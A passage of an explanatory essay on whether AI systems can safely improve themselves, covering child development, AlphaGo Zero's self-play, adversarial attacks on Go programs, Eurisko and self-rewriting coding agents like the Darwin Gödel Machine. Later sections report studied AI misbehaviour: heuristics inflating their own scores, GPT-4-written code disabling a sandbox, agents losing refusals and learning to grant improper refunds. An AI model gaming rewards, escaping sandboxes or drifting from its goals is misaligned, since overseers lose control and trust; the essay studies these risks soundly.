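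The brain also grows far more synapses than it keeps. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in autopsied brains and found that synapse density peaks in the first year of life in the visual cortex, but only after age three in part of the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control. In 2011, Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported that prefrontal neurons have two to three times as many spines in childhood as in adulthood. Spines are the small outgrowths on which most synapses form, and their number keeps falling until about age thirty. Experience influences which connections survive this pruning, but genes largely determine when it happens. Since the child doesn't choose the schedule, pruning resembles a training program that removes weak connections at planned times.

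Working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, also improves. A typical five-year-old can repeat about four digits in order and an adult about seven. Part of this improvement comes from the maturing brain, but knowledge matters too. In 1978, the psychologist Michelene Chi found that children who were good at chess remembered chess positions better than adults who weren't, although the adults remembered more digits. Children can therefore improve their memory for a subject by learning about it, without any change in how their memory works.

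Executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention and actions, develops over the same years. Philip Zelazo and colleagues asked children to sort cards by colour and then by shape. Most three-year-olds continued to sort by colour, even though they could say what the new rule was. By five, most could switch. A child who can't yet act on a new rule would have difficulty carrying out a plan to change how they think.

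Learned strategies come closest to deliberate self-modification. In 1966, John Flavell and colleagues watched children's lips as they tried to remember a series of pictures. Of the 20 five-year-olds, 2 visibly repeated the pictures' names to themselves, compared with 17 of the 20 ten-year-olds. In a later experiment, his group taught the technique to six- and seven-year-olds who hadn't been using it. Their memory improved to about the level of children who already used it, but many stopped using it when they no longer had to.

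A strategy can have a very large effect in a narrow domain. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, 1980) describes a student who raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner, and he grouped the digits into running times, such as a good time for a mile. A few such ideas, refined through a lot of practice, took his digit span far beyond that of ordinary people. When the researchers tested him on letters, he could remember only about six.

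His new strategies were like changes he made himself to a program that runs on the brain. The brain's rules for strengthening synapses presumably stayed the same. Those rules do change in childhood, when some parts of the brain become less adaptable, but genes and experience cause this without the child planning it.

### How much schooling adds

School is humanity's largest deliberate attempt to improve minds. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. On average, an extra year of education raised IQ by about 3.4 points. The average IQ is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

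People with higher IQs tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of schooling on IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study designed to avoid this problem. Studies that compared people with different amounts of schooling, after adjusting for an earlier intelligence test, found an average gain of 1.2 IQ points per year of school. Studies of policy changes, such as laws that forced pupils to stay in school longer, found 2.1 points. The largest estimate, 5.2 points, came from studies of children of almost the same age who were in different school years because their birthdays fell on either side of a cutoff date.

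These figures don't show how many points a whole education adds. Twelve years at 1.2 points each would add 14 points, but twelve at 5.2 would add 62, which is hard to believe. Each additional year may also have a smaller effect. Ritchie and two other colleagues had found in 2015 that education seemed to improve specific skills rather than general intelligence. Schooling can be modestly recursive, since a child who learns to read can learn many other things more easily. But there is no sign that it causes an intelligence explosion, and much of the child's improvement comes from teachers and textbooks.

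IQ scores also don't reflect most of the growth in childhood, because the tests compare people with others of the same age. A five-year-old and an adult can both score 100. Schooling therefore adds little compared with what nearly every child gains through growing up and ordinary learning.

### Whether people keep their goals

Sinick thought that people's goals change, but usually not drastically. Personality studies offer a partial test. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits from Childhood to Old Age* (Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies, which test the same people more than once, to measure how well people kept their position relative to others over about seven years. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the average was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at around thirty and 0.74 between fifty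 and seventy.

Moderate changes in personality can add up. In *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (2016), Mathew Harris and colleagues found almost no relation between teachers' ratings of 174 Scottish pupils and ratings of the same people 63 years later. This may be partly because different people did the ratings and a teacher sees only one side of a pupil. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person who changes little in any one decade will change little over a lifetime.

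Personality traits affect which goals people pursue but aren't goals themselves. Theodore Newcomb's study of Bennington College in Vermont gives more direct evidence about goals. Many of the women who went there in the 1930s came from conservative families and became much more liberal as students. When Newcomb and other researchers contacted them decades later, most were still liberal. Their political goals changed substantially over a few years when they were young and then stayed fairly stable for about half a century.

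People also tend to underestimate such changes. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those a decade older reported. An AI that predicted its own future goals no better would underestimate how far they might drift.

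Sinick's claim holds up fairly well for adults over a decade or two, and less well for children or whole lifetimes. It holds up best against the kind of failure that worried Yudkowsky. Suppose that after a billion updates to their synapses, one person in twenty had goals that their family and friends would find unrecognisable. If the updates failed independently, each would have only a one in 20 billion chance of failing, and no synapse is that reliable. People stay recognisable because their basic drives change little, later experience corrects many errors, and other people object when someone behaves strangely. An AI that could rewrite its own drives would lose the first of these protections, so the human record is mainly evidence about learning within a stable design.

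### Whether human intelligence is universal

Some people think the human mind has already crossed the last important threshold. Hall calls a learning machine universal if it can improve itself without limit. He allows that people might not be universal even if they can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, because both they and the AI might be unable to go any further.

Hall presents serious arguments against universality. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn in set phases, such as the one for language, and their intelligence doesn't grow exponentially. Any efficient learner also needs an inductive bias, a tendency to expect some patterns rather than others, which helps it with some problems and hinders it with others.

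Hall, by contrast, argues that the gap between people and similar animals is so large that it needs a qualitative explanation. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but Hall says their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Archaeologists have since found more signs of Neanderthal invention. Hall puts most weight on the scientific community. One scientist may cling to a mistaken idea for life, but others will try different ones, and Hall sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. He concludes that machines with human-level intelligence could be universal if people built a community of them.

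This would mean that an AI could surpass individual humans with enough copies and no further change to its design. But Hall's evidence is that science hasn't stopped yet, which doesn't show that it never will. He also suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, and suggests, citing little evidence, that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He thinks a faster AI with an IQ of 100 might simply do a lot of work, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself rapidly.

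Yudkowsky thinks a mind that could build new ways of representing each problem would be more general than ours. In his example, an immortal person with endless paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be on the paper. This is a plausible reason to think better designs exist, but it doesn't show how many changes it would take to reach one.

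### Reaching the human level and passing it

A child's mind reaches the adult human level by learning, without redesigning how it learns. So an AI with a learning algorithm as good as a newborn's brain would need no code rewrites to reach that level, though it might need hundreds of millions of weight updates. How many attempts its designers would need to find such an algorithm is a separate question. The few hundred steps evolution has taken since humans and chimpanzees split are a poor guide to that number, because evolution started with an ape's brain and had no foresight.

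No child has grown up to have superhuman intelligence, so childhood provides no direct evidence about getting beyond the human level. But some of the limits on human minds come from biology. Yudkowsky notes that the brain already uses about 20% of the body's energy, that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and that neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second.

A human-level AI could escape some of these limits without changing how it thinks. Hall assumed that computers would keep improving at their historical rate and calculated that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times faster than a person. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He distinguished this speed from better thinking, because a faster mind may be stuck on the same problems.

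An AI could also make copies of itself that share what they learn. For this and similar reasons, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs. They call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts who cooperate on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Fixing the date keeps the standard from rising as better tools make people more capable.

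But groups don't always outperform the best individual. Yudkowsky mentions the chess match in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat the World, a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. Copies of one AI might work together much better than thousands of strangers, but no group of people has ever been able to test this.

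## Go programs that became superhuman without rewriting themselves

Computer programs have learned to play Go better than the best human players. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016, a version of AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version had started by imitating human experts. In 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero reached a much higher level without training on any human games.

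### How self-play works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its single neural network starts with random weights. For any position, the network assigns a probability, *p*(*a*), to each possible move *a*, and forecasts the result as a number *v* from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

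Before choosing a move, the program searches 1,600 possible continuations, starting with moves the network rates highly and spending more of the search on those that turn out well. The search produces probabilities, π(*a*), that are usually much better than the network's original ones. The program picks its move from these, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

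Training adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the result. The second penalises first guesses that differ from the search's choices. The third, with its small constant *c*, keeps the weights from growing too large. If the network gives a move a 10% chance and the search raises it to 40%, training pushes the network towards 40%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it finds still better moves for the network to imitate.

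After every 1,000 weight updates, the program played 400 games between the newest network and the best one so far. The newest network began generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty.

### Counting the steps

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and took 4.9 million games and 700,000 weight updates. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and by the end it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and took 29 million games and 3.1 million updates. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

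These updates were sequential, since each started from the weights the previous one produced. But the cycle of better play producing better training data repeated far fewer times. The program played its games in batches of 25,000, so the three-day run had about 200 batches. If the batches came at a steady rate, the program went from random moves to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in about 100 of them.

People made the larger changes between versions. The table gives each version's Elo rating. A program rated 200 points above its opponent wins about 75% of their games.

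| Version | Elo rating | Main changes that people made |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 | First version |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 | Larger networks, and better games for learning to forecast results |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | New network design, learning algorithm and search |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 5,185 | No human games or hand-designed features |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Not in the same test | One set of methods for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |

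A single design change could make a Go program much stronger. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same games, a more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and using one network instead of two to choose moves and predict the winner added about 600 more.

The program never changed its own learning algorithm. Between the three-day run and the 40-day run, an automatic procedure set up by people used the network from the first run to tune the search settings for the second, so the first run did help improve the second.

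AlphaZero's designers also removed the 400-game test. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero adopted all 700,000 of its updates without checking whether the new network was better. It still passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours and 165,000 updates, and later beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. If each update had carried an independent one in 100,000 chance of permanently ruining the program, AlphaZero would have had less than a 0.1% chance of finishing its training. Bad updates did no permanent harm because later updates could correct the worse play or forecasts they caused. Learning also couldn't change the program's goal, because the rules for scoring a game were outside the network.

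Self-play resembles recursive self-improvement because a better network produces better training data. However, the program's method of learning from that data stays the same, and its progress didn't accelerate. The smaller network passed AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half, while the 40-day run ended about 1,450 points above that level.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. "Foom" is his word for a sudden, very large rise in an AI's abilities. He understood Hanson to believe that accumulated human knowledge and specialised components from many companies would matter more than an AI's basic design. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge of Go, used a simpler design than its predecessors, and played better than they did.

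Yudkowsky had expected such rapid gains to come mainly from self-improvement. But in two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, because people improved and simplified the design. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He later said he could imagine people scaling up a system to somewhat above the human level without recursive self-improvement. Sinick had suggested something similar in 2013.

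Hanson replied that computer scientists had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he expected an AI that could do most of the work in an economy to need the same complexity. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had done more than add a tool, because it had replaced a combination of specialised parts with a single network.

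Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was right that a program could pass the human level quickly without modifying its own design, and Hanson did not dispute that this had happened in Go. But Hanson was asking whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world at nearly everything, and Go is weak evidence about that. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. Even AlphaZero, whose learning algorithm worked for three games, needed a separate network for each.

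### What made Go easier

Go has exact rules and a definite score, and programs can practice it without limit. AlphaGo Zero used the rules to calculate the exact position each move would lead to, so it could try 1,600 continuations before every move. A doctor can't try 1,600 treatments on a patient and undo each one before choosing. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to games like Go, in which neither player has hidden information and one player's gain is the other's loss.

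The program played about 19 games a second. A person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

Yudkowsky's answer to the objection that Go is a closed system was that it was closed for people too, and they still took centuries to learn it. That shows how slowly people learn, but it doesn't answer the objection. A computer can speed up practice at Go almost without limit, but a chemist's experiment or a company's new product takes time however fast the AI thinks. An AI that learned about such things by trial and error might need just as few changes to its learning algorithm, but it would have to update its weights much more slowly.

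### How superhuman the programs are

A Go program can beat every human champion and still have a weakness that an amateur wouldn't. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

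The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by letting the program form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring before KataGo protects it. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the attack also works on other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

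KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions that occurred in the attack. The original adversary stopped winning, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new ones that beat the improved program (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

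Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other. The final KataGo could beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps of search. They also trained a fresh adversary with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search, but *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, gives its win rate at 4,096 steps as only 4%. So the defence helped against some attacks, at least when KataGo searched deeply. A different type of neural network didn't solve the problem either.

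Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the flaw, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never have to correct a mistake they share. They think a robust program will probably need significant design changes. So although a long series of weight updates made KataGo superhuman in ordinary play, more updates of the same kind might never make it superhuman against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. This also supports Yudkowsky's doubts about testing, since millions of games had failed to reveal a flaw that people could exploit.

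### From games to checkable problems

Programs can now learn from a reliable score in tasks other than Go. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In 2025 and 2026, researchers were widely using reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a common way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a checking program scores each one, and training favours answers that score above the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the 4 right answers more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 are wrong, none is above average and the model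 learns nothing from the scores. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the opponent is always equally strong and one side always wins.

Mathematics comes closest to Go. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 after training on millions of problems. A program had translated the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Later systems have surpassed that standard.

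*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes systems in which one AI writes code and another writes tests for it. Tests are less reliable than the score of a Go game, because a program can pass all of them and still contain a mistake. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) combines self-play with formal verification, which can prove that code meets its specification, though the specification may still leave out something its author wanted.

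This work weakens the objection that Go is special. Mathematics and programming are much broader than a board game, and programming is part of improving AI. A single language model can also learn both, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later commented that he thought much of Yudkowsky's essay also applied to the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a simple design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs.

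The objection still applies where nobody can easily check the answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists science, strategy, law and medicine as fields where people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work. *CPMobius* (2026) adds that checkable problems become more expensive to produce as models overtake human experts. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by letting a model write its own problems and judge its own answers, but such a model may learn to repeat itself or drift from what its designers wanted. Millions of updates did no lasting harm in Go because the rules settled who won each game, and training on those results kept correcting the program's errors. A model that judges its own answers has no such protection, so a long series of weight updates may be riskier for it, even if it never changes its learning algorithm.

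## Programs that rewrite their own code

AlphaZero's training updated its weights 700,000 times but did not change its program. A few systems have edited their own programs, but with far fewer successive changes.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the best-known early example, Eurisko, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an idea is occasionally useful, look for a narrower version that is useful more often". Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when to apply it, what to do and its worth. Heuristics had the same format as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could edit another, or itself. The rule above could find a heuristic that rarely helped and create a narrower version of it. If the new version led to good results, its worth rose and Eurisko used it more often.

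In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Trillion Credit Squadron*, a space-battle game with very long rules. The program simulated battles and derived heuristics from them, such as that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one. Its fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. But Lenat had helped by weeding out the program's bad ideas each morning after it ran overnight. In *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), he attributed about 60% of the credit to himself and 40% to the program.

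Some of the new heuristics did harm. In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown describe one that called for deleting every heuristic the program had created. It happened to be one of the first deleted. Another raised its own score by adding its name to the discoverers of other heuristics' best finds. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

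Eurisko's improvements never led to rapid growth. Lenat and Brown explained this by comparing it with AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that discovered mathematical ideas by making small changes to short definitions in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is so close to mathematics, these changes often produced something meaningful. Heuristics took up much more Lisp code, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. Eurisko divided each heuristic into separate entries, which made small changes meaningful again, but only when the entries suited the subject.

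Lenat later concluded that the program mainly lacked knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts by hand. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson agreed that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko's improvements led to too few further improvements, and that it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search.

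Language models offer a partial test of these explanations. They have broad knowledge, and they can propose sensible changes to a page of code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that rewrites a coding agent. The agent is a language model and a program that lets the model read, run and edit code. The system can change the program, including the model's tools and instructions, but not the model's weights. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it uses tests rather than proofs to evaluate changes.

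A run starts with a single agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other is an editor that can only view or replace whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one in each iteration to be the parent of a new agent. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, if neither has any children. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely.

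Another language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own program. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, then on 50 more if the agent can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, it tests the best agents on another 140. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

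Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which took two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. In April 2025, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked scored 51% on the same tasks. A separate run raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

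### Six rewrites out of eighty

The SWE-bench run produced 80 new agents, about 41 of which could still edit code. Only six rewrites separated the best agent from the first, according to the code changes that Zhang and colleagues list for it.

The first of these made the agent check that its solution had changed files other than the tests, and try again if it hadn't. The next two let it view part of a file and replace a single piece of text. The fourth summarised conversations that had become too long for the model. The fifth had the agent write up to three solutions and test them to choose one, and the sixth showed it the earlier solutions and their test results before it wrote another.

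Six rewrites raised the score by 30 percentage points, an average of five points each. If every rewrite had raised the score by the same proportion, each gain would have been about 16.5% of the previous score. At that rate, five more rewrites would take the score above 100%, so the gains would have to shrink even if the agent kept improving.

The effects of individual rewrites also varied widely, and two on this path lowered the score at first. A system that kept only rewrites with an immediate improvement would have rejected both. Some of the smaller changes in score may have been luck. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, a test of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is more than the average gain from a rewrite. The total gain of 30 points is far too large to be luck.

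### How much of the improvement was recursive

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of the tasks, so the full system's score here is higher than its score on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any rewrites | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
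| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

In a simpler version, the first agent wrote every change, so improvements to the agents couldn't improve later rewrites. This version still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so recursion seems to account for somewhat more than a third of the improvement. That may be an overestimate, because the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the simpler one. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap between the two versions on that benchmark is probably not due to chance.

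The archive made a larger difference. Without it, each rewrite started from the latest working agent, so a bad rewrite made all the later ones harder. The agent barely improved in 80 attempts this way, while the full system gained 30 points along a branch of six rewrites.

In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working program that improved itself recursively. Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine is one depends on how much of the process has to improve. In their preprint on introspection, a different group, Zhang and colleagues, classify almost all current systems as weak self-improvers, because a strong one would have to improve the mechanism that makes the improvements. That seems slightly too strict for the Darwin Gödel Machine, since its better agents apparently wrote better rewrites, but its language models, archive and rule for choosing parents stayed the same.

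### What it means that the model stayed fixed

The six rewrites changed how the agent used its language model but left the model itself unchanged. Two of them let the model attempt a task several times and use earlier attempts to guide later ones, so part of the gain came from using more computing power on each task.

The rewrites from the SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%. However, the best agent from the Polyglot run barely improved on the first when it used models other than the one it was tested with during the run. The score rose from 32% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

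Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the best SWE-bench agent's score by 9.5 points, nearly as much as two average rewrites. People had trained the new model, and the system hadn't changed its own code. Counting only code rewrites therefore leaves out much of what determines how capable such an agent is.

A fixed model may also limit progress however many times the agent rewrites its code, because the agent can make only the improvements that its model can generate and carry out. The introspection preprint reports that most systems that improve themselves without human help soon level off, and that language models often make their answers worse when they revise them without outside feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine may not have reached its limit after 80 iterations, and its developers leave open whether a longer run would have done better.

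### Other self-rewriting systems

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs and keeps the best result. The researchers then ran this improver on its own code. It got better over a few rounds with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. This fits the mathematician John von Neumann's idea, which Zhang and colleagues revive in their preprint. He thought that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones.

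The Self-Improving Coding Agent is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system tests its agents, and the best one leads the next round of changes to its own full codebase. Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison reported in 2025 that 15 iterations raised the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks from 17% to 53%. It gained little on reasoning problems that its language model could already solve well without help.

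An agent with a high score isn't necessarily a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the measures these two systems used to choose parents correlated only 0.27 to 0.44 with the long-term improvement of an agent's descendants. Their own system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, and this measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks may therefore be a better parent than one that solves 50%, if its descendants do better.

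The Huxley-Gödel Machine also rewrites the agent's code and leaves the language model fixed. It adds a new agent only when the number of test results, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least as large as the number of agents, rather than running a set number of rounds. For example, if the power were 0.5, 900 test results would allow about 30 agents. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it reached 56.7% on SWE-bench, while the other two systems reached 50% and 53.3%, and it used less than half the computing time of one of them. The Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so its score may understate what it could do.

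AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, mainly rewrites other programs. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method people had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needed. According to DeepMind, the changes that led to this discovery took 15 mutations. A short series of code rewrites can therefore improve on what people had achieved, at least when a computer can check the answer.

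AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This could help improve AlphaEvolve itself, but only through a new generation of Gemini. AlphaEvolve's developers called such gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement takes months.

More recent systems leave less of the process fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make changes, which has brought gains in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. These changes don't form separate rounds, so counting rounds is a poor way to measure how often it modifies itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) changes the agents' evaluators along with the agents. This may keep the tests useful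 as the agents improve, but it makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means a better agent.

### Drift in agents that change themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers found no sign of harmful behaviour in its agents. But a coding score doesn't measure whether an agent has kept its goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent for unsafe behaviour before and after the agents changed themselves. Unsafe behaviour is the closest thing to a change of goals that these experiments measured, but an agent may also become less careful while keeping the same goals.

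One coding agent saved lessons from earlier tasks to use in later ones, while its language model's weights stayed the same. After three rounds, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it successfully produced harmful code had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, a system spent 20 iterations looking for a better way to organise a coding agent's work, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final version generated three answers and combined them into one, favouring detailed answers. This looked harmless, but when someone asks for harmful code, a more detailed answer can do more harm.

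Shao and colleagues also tested language models that set their own coding problems and learned from trying to solve them. The models gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. In general, models that trained themselves became less safe even when their training data contained nothing obviously harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

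A customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. It saved its experiences over 100 rounds of simulated conversations, and its behaviour stayed stable for the first 50. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, so their measurement of the collapse is rough.

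Siwei Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025). When breaking a rule repeatedly brought higher rewards, models that started out well behaved learned to break it. In groups of agents, the behaviour could also spread by imitation.

### Whether the failures have a fixed probability

The coding agent with a memory lost about 18% of its remaining refusals per round, and the reorganised agent lost about 9% per iteration. These figures measure average drift, not the chance that one change ruins the agent. Each round of memory also covered many tasks, and the best way of organising the work may have been fewer than 20 changes away from the first.

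The customer-service agent is easier to fit into the survival calculation because it had one clear failure, a collapse at round 60. This suggests a failure chance of about 1 in 60 per round. But with only one collapse, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 17, even if the chance is constant. The estimate would also apply only to that agent in that setting.

Zelikman and colleagues ran the Self-Taught Optimizer's code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. In this larger sample of 10,000 attempted improvements, GPT-4 wrote code that turned off the sandbox about 0.4% of the time. Turning off a sandbox isn't always fatal, and a reviewer could reject the code before anyone ran it. If turning off the sandbox were always fatal and nobody checked the code, a system would have about a 2% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

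Agents can damage their own abilities much more often than that. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, about 39 of the 80 rewrites produced an agent that could no longer edit code properly. If the system had adopted every rewrite without testing it, six rewrites in a row would have had about a 2% chance of leaving a working agent. The tests and the archive made these failures almost harmless, because the system could discard a broken copy and return to an earlier agent. These safeguards would protect much less against a change in goals, since an agent with different goals may still write excellent code.

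The failures don't look independent either. When the first agent wrote every change, 67.5% of the new agents were broken, compared with about 49% in the full system. This is modest evidence for Sinick's suggestion that a system can make safer changes as it improves, although the selection of parents from the archive may explain part of the difference.

Drift in behaviour can have the opposite effect. Once the customer-service agent stored its lesson about refunds, that lesson could influence every later conversation. The self-trained models gradually became less safe, and later training didn't cancel out the earlier losses. Steinhardt's martingale requires that an AI's expected quality never fall, and the safety of these agents didn't meet that condition.

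A shared cause can also make many failures easier to prevent. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, and to judge each situation for themselves. This instruction reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour in scenarios like the one with refunds from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the 99.4% measured before the agent began saving lessons.

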